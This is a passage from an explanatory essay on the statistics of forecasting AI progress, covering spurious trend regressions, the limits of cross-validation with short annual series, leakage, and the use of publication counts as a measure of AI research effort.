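Granger and Newbold recommended looking at the errors of the fitted equation. The Durbin–Watson statistic is about 2 when each error is unrelated to the one before and close to 0 when neighbouring errors are alike. In their simulations with a single random-walk predictor, the statistic averaged 0.32. They concluded that an equation with a very low value is wrong in some way, whatever its R-squared. Phillips showed in a 1985 working paper that for independent random walks the statistic tends to zero as the sample grows.

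The Durbin–Watson statistic would not reveal the problem with A and B, though. Two-thirds of log A rises by 0.20 a year, exactly as fast as log B, so subtracting it from log B removes the trend and leaves only independent disturbances. The statistic is therefore close to 2, even though the two series are unrelated. Although a low value is good evidence of a problem, a regression between two trends can be spurious even when the value is normal.

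### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for a fixed trend is to fit a line to each series, subtract it, and correlate the remainders. For A and B, only the independent disturbances remain. Hendry describes an early example from 1901, when the economist R. H. Hooker compared the marriage rate with trade between 1861 and 1895. Hooker measured each series against its moving average and found that the short-run relation was the opposite of the long-run one, which he attributed to trends in population and trade.

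Removing a trend works only if the trend has the assumed shape. A straight line fitted to a random walk leaves long swings above and below the line, and the swings in two unrelated series can correlate by chance, just as the original values did. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1986) examines this "spurious detrending".

For random walks the natural remedy is differencing, which means replacing each value with its change from the year before. The change in a random walk is simply that year's shock, so the standard test works again, as the last column of the table shows. Granger and Newbold cite an equation that explained British consumption from 1947 to 1962 by the money stock and one kind of spending. It had a corrected R-squared of 0.99 in the original values and −0.03 in the changes. (The correction can push the figure slightly below zero when the predictors explain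 nothing.)

Differencing causes problems when the trend is actually fixed. Each disturbance in log A enters two successive changes, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This increases the typical disturbance from 0.30 to 0.42, and neighbouring changes are no longer independent. Granger and Newbold found a mild version of this problem in series that combined a random walk with separate noise. After differencing, the test gave about 10 false alarms in 100 instead of 5. Differencing also wastes information about growth, because the average yearly change in log A depends only on its first and last values. That average estimates the slope about half as precisely as a line fitted to all 23 points.

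Both remedies leave little information for detecting a real link in a short series. Suppose the yearly departures of two indicators from their trends have a true correlation of 0.4, a substantial link. With 23 years of data, an analyst who has removed the trends needs an observed correlation of about 0.42 for statistical significance, and would miss the link more often than not.

Cointegration is a third approach, which Clive Granger introduced around 1980. Two random walks are cointegrated if some combination of them does not drift, so they keep a stable long-run relation even though each one wanders. Hendry's example is prices in Britain and the United States. British prices rose more than fiftyfold in a little over a century, and the pound lost roughly three-quarters of its value in dollars. Yet the real exchange rate, which combines both price levels with the currency rate, was nearly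 the same in the 1990s as in 1872. Differencing discards this kind of evidence, which concerns the levels of the series, and Hendry had argued against "blanket differencing" for that reason.

But the real exchange rate in that example strayed as much as 20 percent above and almost 40 percent below its starting point, sometimes for long periods. Someone with only 23 years of data could easily have mistaken such a departure for a permanent one. As a rough calculation, suppose that a stable relation exists and that 20 percent of any gap closes each year, so 80 percent remains. Without a stable relation, 100 percent would remain. With 23 observations, the standard error of the estimated remaining share is about 0.125, so the two cases are only 1.6 standard errors apart. The usual test requires more than three, so it would normally fail to find the relation.

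Cointegration tests also require the series to be random walks. A test on A and B would usually indicate a stable relation, because log B minus two-thirds of log A has no trend. An analyst would first have to establish whether the series have fixed trends or are random walks, which is hard with two dozen observations.

### Why rising predictors cannot share out the credit

Log A and log B can also illustrate multicollinearity, the overlap among predictors that led the 2021 study to use ridge regression. Suppose that an analyst uses both to estimate the year. The estimate advances by one year per year whenever

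0.30 × (weight on A) + 0.20 × (weight on B) = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and many of them fit the data about equally well. The last column of the table shows what happens if A stops growing at the end of the record while B continues for another ten years.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Typical error, in years | Estimated advance over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
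| 3.33 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 years |
| 2.31 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 3.1 years |
| 1.00 | 3.50 | 1.1 | 7.0 years |
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.5 | 10.0 years |

The typical errors of the first three pairs differ by only a few months, which is barely detectable with 23 observations, but their estimates differ by up to seven years once the predictors stop trending together. The variance inflation factor is about 14, so the standard error of each weight is nearly four times what it would be if A and B were uncorrelated. The most accurate pair, in the second row, gives A more weight than B only because A rises more steeply relative to its noise.

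Ridge regression can give weight to a predictor that has no effect. Suppose two predictors are identical in the data and the response depends only on the first. Weights of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, but so do 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1, 0.5 and 13 respectively, so it favours the even split.

This is an improvement over 3 and −2, a solution that ordinary regression can come close to when two predictors are nearly identical. It also gives reasonable predictions as long as the predictors keep moving together. However, it cannot recover information that the data lack, and if the predictors diverge, the forecast depends on how the penalty split the weight between them. Ridge regression also does nothing about spurious trends, because shrinking the weights leaves the trends in the data.

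### When a shared trend has a cause

Some series rise together because one drives the other. Yule's experiments showed that unrelated series could easily produce high correlations, but they could not show that marriages and mortality were unrelated. He relied on common sense for that. Common sense suggests that memory prices and AI are related, since cheaper memory allows larger programs.

Suppose that B does depend on A, so that log B equals two-thirds of log A plus an independent disturbance of 0.3. Before the trends are removed, the expected R-squared is 0.95, compared with 0.93 when the two are unrelated, so an analyst can't use it to tell the cases apart. After they are removed, the expected correlation is 0.55 instead of zero, and an analyst with 23 years of data would detect it roughly three times in four.

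Suppose instead that the disturbances in A are measurement errors, and that B depends on the true, smooth value of A. A then causes everything in B except B's own noise, but the data look exactly like those of the unrelated pair. Removing the trend or taking yearly changes would discard the whole signal, and no statistical test on these two series could recover it. These adjustments can also miss an effect that builds up over many years. If research improves AI by slowly accumulating methods, a year with unusually few papers need not be followed by a year of unusually slow progress.

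Granger and Newbold acknowledged that differencing was not a universal solution and suggested fitting equations to both the original values and the changes. They argued that a sound theory about levels implies an equivalent one about changes, so nothing is lost by checking both. That holds when the theory is exact about timing and the data have no measurement error, but they also noted that economic theories are usually vague about delays and that data almost always contain measurement errors. A correlation near zero between yearly changes is therefore weak evidence against a slow effect, particularly in a short series.

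Better evidence has to come from cases where the suspected cause departs from its trend for an independent reason. If A stopped growing and B depended on it, B would stop growing too. Ten years later, B would be 2.0 below its old trend on the logarithmic scale, nearly seven times the typical disturbance, so one clear break can be more informative than two decades of small fluctuations. The slower fall in memory prices after 2010 was a break of this kind. AI improved quickly afterward, which is evidence against memory prices being its main driver, although other changes, such as higher spending on computing, could have hidden the effect of the slowdown.

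Researchers can also remove a trend common to several places or fields by comparing ones where the indicator grew at different times. For computing power, they can also train the same kind of program with different amounts of computation and measure how well each version performs. The result of this experiment doesn't depend on when each version was trained, so a shared trend over time cannot produce it.

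## What cross-validation shows with few annual observations

Cross-validation scores an equation on observations that were not used to fit it, which can help expose misleading trends. The 2021 study used two forms, PRESS and five-fold. With only two dozen yearly values, though, cross-validation mostly measures how well an equation fills one-year gaps in the record, while a forecast of the singularity has to extend decades past the end of the record.

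### PRESS and random folds

PRESS adds up the squared errors from leave-one-out validation. For an ordinary least-squares regression there is a shortcut that needs only one fit:

PRESS = sum over all i of (e_i / (1 − h_ii))²

Here i numbers the observations and e_i is the residual of observation i from the line fitted to all the data. The leverage h_ii is the amount by which the fitted line rises at that point when the observation itself rises by one unit. For a straight line with the year as predictor,

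h_ii = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)² / S

where n is the number of observations, x_i is the year of observation i, x̄ is the average year, and S is the sum of (x_j − x̄)² over all observations j.

In the invented five-year series of components per chip, the average year is 2 and S is 10, so the last observation, from year 4, has a leverage of 1/5 + 4/10 = 0.6. Its residual was −0.2, so its leave-one-out error is −0.2/(1 − 0.6) = −0.5. Refitting without year 4 gives the line 6.1 + 1.1 × year, which predicts 10.5 for that year. The observed value was 10, so the error is again −0.5.

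Observations at the ends of a series have the most leverage because no observations beyond them constrain the line. With 23 yearly observations, leverage runs from 0.04 in the middle to 0.16 at each end. The leave-one-out errors are therefore only about 5 to 20 percent larger than the ordinary residuals, so PRESS for a straight line through 23 points adds little information beyond the fit itself.

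K-fold cross-validation splits the data into k random groups, or folds, and leaves out one at a time. With five folds, a 23-year series has four or five years in each.

### Filling gaps instead of forecasting

When an analyst leaves out one year of 23, both neighbouring years stay in the fitted data unless the omitted year is the first or last. With five random folds, an interior year still keeps both neighbours about 69 percent of the time and at least one about 98 percent of the time. On average, only 2.4 of the 23 predictions are for years outside the fitted range, nearly always by a year or two. The same is true when the model predicts the year from the indicators, as in the 2021 study, because the indicator values for a missing year are still close to those of the years around it.

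Rolling-origin testing is closer to what a forecaster does, because it never uses later years to predict earlier ones. It fits the equation to the early part of the series, predicts a later year, then moves the forecast's starting point forward and repeats. Christoph Bergmeir, in a subsection of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), describes it as moving data step by step from the end of the series into the training set. The fitted period can grow with each step or keep a fixed length. *lassopack* (2019), an article on regression software, illustrates both versions.

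The difference in results can be large. For example, suppose an analyst fits straight lines to 23 years of a random walk with drift, which plausibly describes some hardware series. The yearly shocks are 0.3 on the natural-log scale, and each rolling-origin fit uses at least ten years. The typical errors in the table are root mean squares calculated from the formulas for a fitted line.

| Test | Predictions available | Typical error (log scale) | As a ratio |
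|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 23 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| Rolling origin, 1 year ahead | 13 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Rolling origin, 5 years ahead | 9 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Rolling origin, 10 years ahead | 4 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| Actual forecast, 25 years ahead | 0 | 2.40 | 11 |

Leave-one-out validation suggests that the line is typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the typical error for the forecast that matters is a factor of 11.

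Rolling-origin testing gives more realistic errors, but a short annual record allows few tests. If the first fit uses ten years, even one 25-year-ahead test needs a 35-year record. The four ten-year forecasts in the table all include years 14 to 20, so a single unusual stretch in those years could make all of them look good or all of them look bad. Pooling the records of many technologies, as large backtests of hardware trends do, is one way to get more forecasts to score.

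### Blocked folds

Ecologists have the same difficulty with maps as forecasters have with yearly series, because neighbouring observations tend to be alike. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) tested blocked validation, which leaves out blocks of neighbouring observations. They simulated the abundance of a species on 100 landscapes of 50 by 50 cells and fitted a flexible machine-learning model to each. They then measured each model's true error by applying it to the other 99 landscapes. Random folds gave error estimates that were much too low. Blocked validation came closer to the true error, provided that the blocks were substantially larger than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated.

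Another of their simulations tested how well several methods choose between models. They generated body masses for 50 hypothetical species from a curve with three parameters, with similar errors for closely related species, and had each method pick one of eight curves of increasing complexity. Random folds, ordinary leave-one-out validation and a standard regression scored with the Akaike criterion found the right curve in only 12 to 18 percent of the simulations, and usually picked one that was too complex. A regression that modelled the dependence between relatives was right 60 percent of the time. Blocked folds also did well, as did leave-one-out validation with a buffer, which also leaves out the close relatives of the missing species. When someone chooses a growth curve for a hardware series, extra bends that track a few neighbouring years will likewise improve the score under random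 folds, and they can make the forecast for 2045 wildly wrong.

Random folds are too optimistic partly because errors are correlated and partly because a predictor with no effect on the response can still absorb the response's trend. Roberts and colleagues give the example of an antelope population that depends partly on rainfall and partly on things nobody measured. If those things change along with rainfall, their effect is included in the model's estimate for rainfall, and the residuals show no obvious problem. In their study of Douglas fir in western North America, the residuals were essentially uncorrelated beyond about 220 kilometres, yet accuracy kept falling at much larger distances from the training data. They suspected that the underlying conditions changed from region to region and that the model had fitted local patterns that did not hold elsewhere.

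Leaving out a block of a trending series often removes a whole range of predictor values, so the test includes some extrapolation. This makes the estimated error too high for someone who only wants to fill gaps, but it is useful for a forecaster. Roberts and colleagues describe repeating the test with larger and larger gaps to find a "forecast horizon", the distance at which predictions stop being useful. In the random walk above, someone who could tolerate errors of a factor of 2 would reach that horizon in less than five years.

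Short series may be impossible to split into independent blocks. Roberts and colleagues note that if the correlation extends over more than half the range of the data, no arrangement of folds can be independent. If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.8 for each additional year of separation, it falls to about 0.1 at ten years. A 23-year record fits only two ten-year blocks.

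### When ordinary folds are valid

There is one class of time-series model for which random folds have a theoretical defence. An autoregressive model predicts each value from earlier values of the same series, for example

next value = 0.8 × present value + shock.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that standard k-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated, because the predictors then account for the dependence between years and only unpredictable noise remains. This holds even if a model includes more past values than it needs, but generally not if it includes too few, because its errors will still be correlated.

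Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes even this. If the analyst leaves out year 10, that year's shock still affects the values of later years, which remain in the data and help determine the fitted coefficient. The prediction for year 10 is therefore not independent of the error that the test is meant to measure. This generally biases the score, and the bias can differ between models and change which one scores best. The bias shrinks as the series gets longer. Lusompa gives a mathematical argument but does not estimate how large the bias would be in practice. It may be small for many series, but two dozen years of data are too few to assume this.

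Neither side of this dispute gives much reassurance to someone who regresses the year on paper counts and memory prices. That regression does not include past values of the year among its predictors, so the result of Bergmeir and colleagues does not cover it.

### How much information 23 years contain

If each error resembles the one before, 23 observations hold less information than 23 independent ones. For estimating an average, a common approximation of the effective sample size is

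n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between neighbouring values, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further year. With r = 0.8,

23 × 0.2/1.8 = 2.6.

The formula is meant for long series, and the exact figure for 23 values is 3.2. Either way, the average of 23 annual values is about as uncertain as the average of three independent measurements.

Cross-validation estimates the size of the errors, which is somewhat easier. If the errors are normally distributed and neighbouring errors have a correlation r of 0.8, their squares have a correlation of r², or 0.64, and the same approximation gives about five independent values. The estimated typical error is then uncertain by roughly a third, compared with about 15 percent for 23 independent errors. At that precision, a difference as small as the one between the two lowest PRESS values in the 2021 study would not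 be meaningful, even if the units matched.

Even independent observations can be too few for cross-validation to estimate accuracy precisely. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured how far cross-validated accuracy strays from true accuracy when a program sorts cases into two categories, such as patients and healthy people. The typical bounds were ±15 percentage points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100 and ±3 with 1,000, and correlated cases could make them wider. These figures do not carry over directly to a regression, where each observation gives the size of an error rather than only whether a prediction was right. But in both settings, the usual error bar, calculated from the spread of results across folds, wrongly treats those results as independent when the folds share most of their training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, formulas of this kind gave bounds at most 0.7 times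 as wide as they should have been.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, found a similar problem in a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 possible predictors, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10 percent.

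They also proved that, for least-squares regression with independent, bell-curve errors, the cross-validation score is a better estimate of the average error of equations fitted to many other data sets of the same kind than of the error of the equation at hand. The score depends only on the residuals, while the equation's true error depends on how far its coefficients are from the correct ones. The proof uses the classical result that, once the predictor values are fixed, the residuals are independent of the errors in the coefficients, so if chance has made the slope of a line too steep, this can't be detected from the residuals.

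An average over other data sets has a clear meaning in medicine, where researchers can recruit another group of patients, but there is only one history of memory prices. A forecaster who extends that history to 2045 depends on the one slope it happened to produce, and the effect of a small error in that slope grows with every year of the forecast.

### The textbook prediction interval

Regression textbooks do provide a formula that takes the distance of a forecast into account. If s is the standard deviation of the residuals, the standard error of a prediction for year x₀ is

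s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S).

The 1 stands for the disturbance in the new year itself, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. With years numbered 1 to 23, the average is 12 and S is 1,012. A forecast 25 years past the end is for year 48, which is 36 years from the average:

√(1 + 0.043 + 36²/1,012) = √2.32 = 1.52.

The standard error 25 years ahead is thus only about 1.5 times the residual standard deviation, compared with 1.09 times for a forecast one year ahead. A 95 percent interval extends about 2.1 standard errors on each side. For indicator A of the previous section, whose disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 25-year interval is ±0.95 on the log scale, or a factor of 2.6 in either direction, which is surprisingly narrow for a forecast that far ahead.

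It is also correct, provided that the straight line continues and the errors are independent. Indicator A meets both conditions because its data were invented to meet them. For the random walk in the table, the same formula gives a typical 25-year error of about 0.59, a quarter of the actual 2.40, and a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the outcome less than half the time. The formula also does not account for changes in the underlying growth rate, such as the one that made the extrapolation of Moore's 1965 line more than ten thousand times too high by 1995.

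A better statistical model helps with the first of these failures. Treating the series as a random walk with drift gives an interval that widens much faster. But 23 years of data are often too few to tell a random walk from a fixed trend with correlated errors, so choosing between a narrow and a wide interval is largely a matter of judgement.

### Leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between predictors and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers from 17 fields that had reported such errors, affecting 294 studies in total. They also checked research on predicting civil wars and found leakage in every paper that claimed complex machine-learning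 models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better.

Several of their eight types of leakage apply to yearly indicators. Temporal leakage occurs when a model meant to predict the future is trained on data from after the test period. Random folds and leave-one-out validation do this by design. To predict 2010, for example, they use data from later years, which a forecaster in 2010 would not have had.

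Data leakage also occurs when researchers prepare the data or select predictors before splitting off the test set. If an analyst looks at all 23 years to choose a transformation or discard awkward observations, the years later used for testing have already influenced the equation. A clean test would repeat those steps inside each fold, using only the training years.

The DRAM series in the 2021 study may be a third case. If its last 14 values are industry forecasts from 2004, the forecasters presumably had the earlier trend in mind. Testing a prediction of a left-out "price" for 2012 would then compare one extrapolation with another, and close agreement would be weak evidence about actual memory prices.

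### Picking the best of many scores

Choosing the equation with the lowest cross-validation error also tends to make that error an underestimate. Suppose an analyst tries five indicators with four curve shapes each, and all 20 equations have the same true error. Their scores will still differ by chance. If each score rests on 23 independent errors and the scores are independent of one another, the lowest will typically be about a quarter below the true error. If each score carries only as much information as five independent errors, the lowest will be roughly half the true error. Scores for equations fitted to the same series tend to err in the same direction, which reduces the effect in practice but does not eliminate it.

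Varoquaux showed this with real brain scans. The task was to tell whether a person was looking at faces or at places, but he swapped the labels in every second session so that no method should have done better than the 50 percent expected by chance. He then ran almost 50 standard variations of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the best one scored 52 percent. On some subsets of six sessions the best reached 57 percent, and with four sessions it reached 71 percent. Reporting only the best variation from four sessions would therefore have produced a false finding.

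The standard way to avoid this bias is to hold out some data while choosing a model, then score only the chosen model on them. Holding out five of the 23 years would leave 18 for choosing and fitting, and the errors in those five neighbouring years would be strongly correlated. A forecaster can instead choose one indicator and one curve before looking at the data, or publish the equation and wait for new observations. Both avoid the bias without holding out any data. However, waiting is slow, and most people who work on hardware trends already know roughly what the curves look like, so they can rarely choose in advance without being influenced by the data.

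### No outcome to hold out

All of these methods require data on the outcome being predicted, and there are none for the singularity because it has not happened. For chess ratings, by contrast, a forecaster in 1995 could have withheld the previous ten years of ratings, predicted them from earlier ones and compared the predictions with the actual ratings.

The 2021 study held out calendar years, so even a PRESS of zero would mean only that its equation predicted the year of every row in its data exactly. Better-designed folds or another century of memory prices would not change that. A forecaster could hold out lesser milestones that have already occurred, such as a program beating the world chess champion, and check whether an indicator would have predicted their dates correctly. That would test the indicator, but applying the result to the singularity would assume that the singularity depends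 on the indicator in the same way those milestones did.

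## Publication counts as a measure of AI research

A count of AI papers depends on which papers the database holds and which of them the search classes as AI. Priyadarshini and colleagues took their counts from PubMed, which indexes biomedical research. PubMed covers hospital studies that use standard neural networks to read X-rays, but it leaves out most of the conference papers in which machine-learning researchers publish new methods. Growth in its count therefore reflects the spread of AI through medicine more than improvement in AI itself.

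### What the databases hold

arXiv is a free online repository of preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. Its counter, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), stood at 2.98 million in March 2026, covering all fields since 1991. OpenAlex is an open catalogue that gathers records from journals, conferences, books and repositories, arXiv among them. Scopus, a commercial database, covers publications that its reviewers have selected, so it misses work that appears only as a preprint.

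The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses OpenAlex to count English-language AI publications. The count rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, when it was 6.3 percent higher than in 2023. Its chart for 2024 shows 124,000 journal articles and about 62,000 each of conference papers and repository papers.

The same report puts AI at 40.9 percent of all computer-science publications in OpenAlex, which implies about 630,000 computer-science publications in 2024. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer-science articles. Since arXiv's yearly total has been rising, OpenAlex must have held at least 4.6 times as many computer-science publications as arXiv for 2024. The arXiv count for 2025 would be 15,395 higher if it included papers listed mainly in another field, such as statistics, with computer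 science as a second one.

A change of method within a single source can affect publication counts as much as a change of database. The 2023 edition of the AI Index counted about 200,000 AI publications for 2010, while the 2024 edition counted about 88,000.

The databases disagree about growth too:

| What the count covers | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI categories on arXiv | Up to the early 2020s | 44% | 1.9 years |
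| All computer science on arXiv | 2018–2025 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| English-language AI publications in OpenAlex | 2013–2024 | 9% | 8.2 years |

The first row comes from *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022), which found that the monthly number of papers doubled roughly every 23 months. At that rate, the count would have grown more than fiftyfold over the eleven years in which the OpenAlex count grew two and a half times. Differences in period and definition explain only some of the gap. arXiv's count also rises when researchers start posting papers they would previously have published only in a journal or at a conference, and OpenAlex would have recorded many of those papers anyway.

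### Names and dates

A simple search for "artificial intelligence" misses papers that use a narrower term, so the AI Index uses an automatic classifier. It matches each title and abstract against a list of 15,000 computer-science topics, looks for related topics by similarity of meaning, then removes outliers and adds broader headings. One paper can have several topics. About 196,000 of the 258,000 AI publications for 2024, or three-quarters, carry the label "machine learning". If PubMed's papers overlap to a similar degree, many papers entered the 2021 regression twice, once as AI and once as machine learning.

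Searches for a fixed phrase can miss relevant papers because the popular topics in AI change. Krenn and colleagues extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers and linked any two that appeared together. The most connected concept was "decision tree" in 1994, "machine learning" in 1996, "logic program" in 2000 and "neural network" in 2005. "Machine learning" returned to the top in 2013 and "neural network" in 2015. A forecaster who chose "logic program" as the search term in 2000 would have missed most later research.

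Names can also go out of fashion while the research continues. The Shape of Code, a blog about software-engineering data, examined 15,899 software-engineering preprints posted since January 2022. The share of titles containing "LLM" or "large language model" seems to have peaked at the end of 2024. The blog attributes this to the term no longer being new, since titles have to attract attention with a few words.

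The date used in a search can create a false trend. Peter Woit noticed that arXiv search counts for theoretical high-energy physics rose from 780 papers for December 2024 to 1,192 for December 2025, and he speculated about AI-generated papers. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, reproduced the monthly counts but noticed that the search had used the date of each paper's most recent version. The December 2025 count therefore included older papers last revised that month, while the December 2024 count left out papers from that month that had since been revised.

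Incomplete years cause the opposite error. The PubMed counts in the 2021 study ran to 31 March 2020. If an analyst entered those three months as a whole year, both paper counts would be about a quarter of their proper size, and the study's first equation would give a date 4.7 years too early for that row. The final year's count can be unreliable even after the year ends, because databases take time to add records and to match preprints with the journals that later publish them. Older totals also change, though usually by less. arXiv's total of computer-science articles for 2019 was 46,514 in 2024 and 47,408 two years later.

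### Papers as an input to progress

A paper is a product of research, but for forecasting AI it makes more sense to treat papers as a rough measure of the effort that goes into it. Economists who study innovation relate that effort to progress with an idea-production equation. One common form is

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of a program. I is the research input, usually the number of researchers or spending adjusted for their wages. The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale. The other two parameters determine what more research achieves:

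- λ (lambda) measures the effect of more research at a given time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make the technology grow twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement. If it is positive, the effort has to keep growing to maintain the pace.

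Moore's law is the best-known example of a positive β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research effort on semiconductors by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors per chip kept growing at about 35 percent a year, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, therefore fell by about 7 percent a year, a decline that a chart of transistor counts alone doesn't show.

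Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) applied the same approach to machine learning. It found rapidly diminishing returns to additional researchers in computer vision, language processing and learning on graphs (data organised as networks).

Estimating λ and β separately is much harder than showing that returns diminish. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey methods that range from comparing average growth rates to Bayesian inference, and explain why short series often cannot pin the parameters down. The difficulty follows from the equation itself. If the technology grows at a steady rate, the rise in I^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so

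λ × growth rate of I = β × growth rate of A.

Only the ratio λ/β can be calculated from this. For Moore's law it is 0.35/0.068, or about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort eventually went with about five doublings of transistor count. Many pairs of values have that ratio and fit a perfectly steady record equally well, but they disagree about what happens once the effort changes:

| | λ = 1, β = 0.19 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.08 |
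|---|---|---|
| Growth while effort rises 6.8% a year | 35% | 35% |
| Growth just after a sudden doubling of effort | 70% | 46% |
| Growth 20 years after effort stops rising | 15% | 23% |

A researcher needs years in which effort departed from its trend to choose between the columns, and a short series may contain few or none. Measurement errors make this harder, since an apparent departure may be a counting mistake.

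For AI, even the ratio depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Suppose, as a round number, that AI programs double in efficiency every year. Then λ/β equals the doubling time of the research input in years. It would be 1.9 using the count by Krenn and colleagues, 3.8 using all computer science papers on arXiv, and 8.2 using OpenAlex. Paper counts also leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Most of that capacity is not used for research, but if research computing grew at the same rate and were the only input that mattered, the ratio would be about 0.6.

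The ratio λ/β matters for the singularity. If AI systems did all the research, so that I rose in proportion to A, the growth rate would vary as A^(λ−β). Progress would then speed up if λ/β was above 1 and slow down if it was below 1. The first case resembles the intelligence explosion that Good described. In this example, a forecaster would predict that acceleration by using paper counts as the input, but not by using computing power.

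### Whether papers lead or follow

A rising publication count could give early warning of advances in AI if papers come before them, but if papers come afterward, the count mostly records advances that have already happened. Technology forecasters often assume that papers come first. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, forecasters widely use "tech mining", the statistical analysis of publications and similar records.

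Publication data can predict further publications. Krenn and colleagues tested ten methods for predicting which pairs of concepts, not yet mentioned together in any paper, would appear together one, three or five years later. Given one pair that did appear and one that did not, the best methods ranked them correctly up to 93 percent of the time. For pairs that went on to appear in at least three papers, the figure was above 99.5 percent. The most accurate methods relied on hand-designed features, such as the number of neighbours each concept had in the concept network. The topics of AI research are evidently quite predictable, but the test did not measure whether the resulting papers made AI more capable.

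Comparing yearly levels of papers and capability cannot show which comes first, because two series that both trend over time will correlate at any lag. For the unrelated indicators A and B, shifting either one by three years lowers the expected R-squared only from 0.93 to 0.91. A useful test would have to compare changes in growth.

Such changes are visible on arXiv. The number of new computer-science articles rose from 38,163 in 2018 to 47,408 in 2019 and 59,288 in 2020, or about 25 percent a year. Growth then slowed to 9 percent a year, bringing the count to 70,084 in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and from 2022 to 2025 the count again grew by 25 percent a year.

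Anyone watching for a surge in papers would have had no warning of ChatGPT, because growth in their number had just slowed. The later acceleration is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused a surge, because growth only returned to its earlier rate. If the series started in 2020 instead of 2018, the acceleration would look like a clear response to ChatGPT. The pandemic may also have disrupted the middle years, and the figures cover all of computer science, not just AI.

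The topics of AI papers seem to follow major results more closely than the total number of papers does. In 2012, a neural network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Three years later, "neural network" again became the most connected concept in the data from Krenn and colleagues. The use of "LLM" in titles peaked about two years after ChatGPT. Both cases fit a pattern in which a striking result draws other researchers to a topic. But the result usually rests on earlier papers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in a single 2017 paper. A count gives every paper the same weight, so that paper added only one to the year's total, and the total can rise well after the few papers that led to the growth.

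Research on patents suggests that weighting by citations helps. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, compared 28 technologies with known rates of improvement. Those rates had a correlation of 0.76 with a measure based on how often later patents cited a technology's patents within a few years. Because the comparison is between technologies, a shared trend over time cannot explain the correlation. The result supports using early citations to tell fast-improving technologies from slow ones, but it does not show whether a rise in citations would predict faster improvement in a single technology, such as AI.

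### How language models change the count

The number of papers in a database is a product of three things:

papers = researchers × papers per researcher × share of papers that enter the database

Forecasters usually care about the first term, as a measure of effort. Recent AI systems have affected the other two.

Language models make papers quicker to write. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million PubMed abstracts for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became far more common than earlier years suggested they would. They estimated that researchers used language models on at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024, and on as many as 40 percent in some groups of papers. The estimate doesn't measure how many additional papers resulted, since some researchers may have used a model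 only to polish the abstract of a paper they would have published anyway.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) measured output directly, using about two million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. It identified likely users of language models from the text of their abstracts. After adopting the tools, authors on arXiv posted about a third more papers than comparable authors who had not. The difference was more than 50 percent on bioRxiv and SSRN, which mainly host preprints in biology and the social sciences, respectively. Some of these differences may be due to selection, since people about to write more papers have more reason to adopt a writing tool.

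Even if language models caused the whole difference, they would not explain most of the recent growth. Adoption by every arXiv author would have raised output by a third, but the number of computer-science articles rose by 95 percent between 2022 and 2025. However, the study's data end in mid-2024, and later models can do much more of the work of producing a paper.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that the quality of the writing had become a less useful guide to the quality of the research. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without language models, but with a worse chance for papers written with them. Moderators of preprint servers, who rarely have time to study a paper in depth, can therefore rely less on the writing to judge it. The engineering preprint server engrXiv (2025) reported an influx of plausible-sounding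 AI-generated papers and declined roughly half of its submissions.

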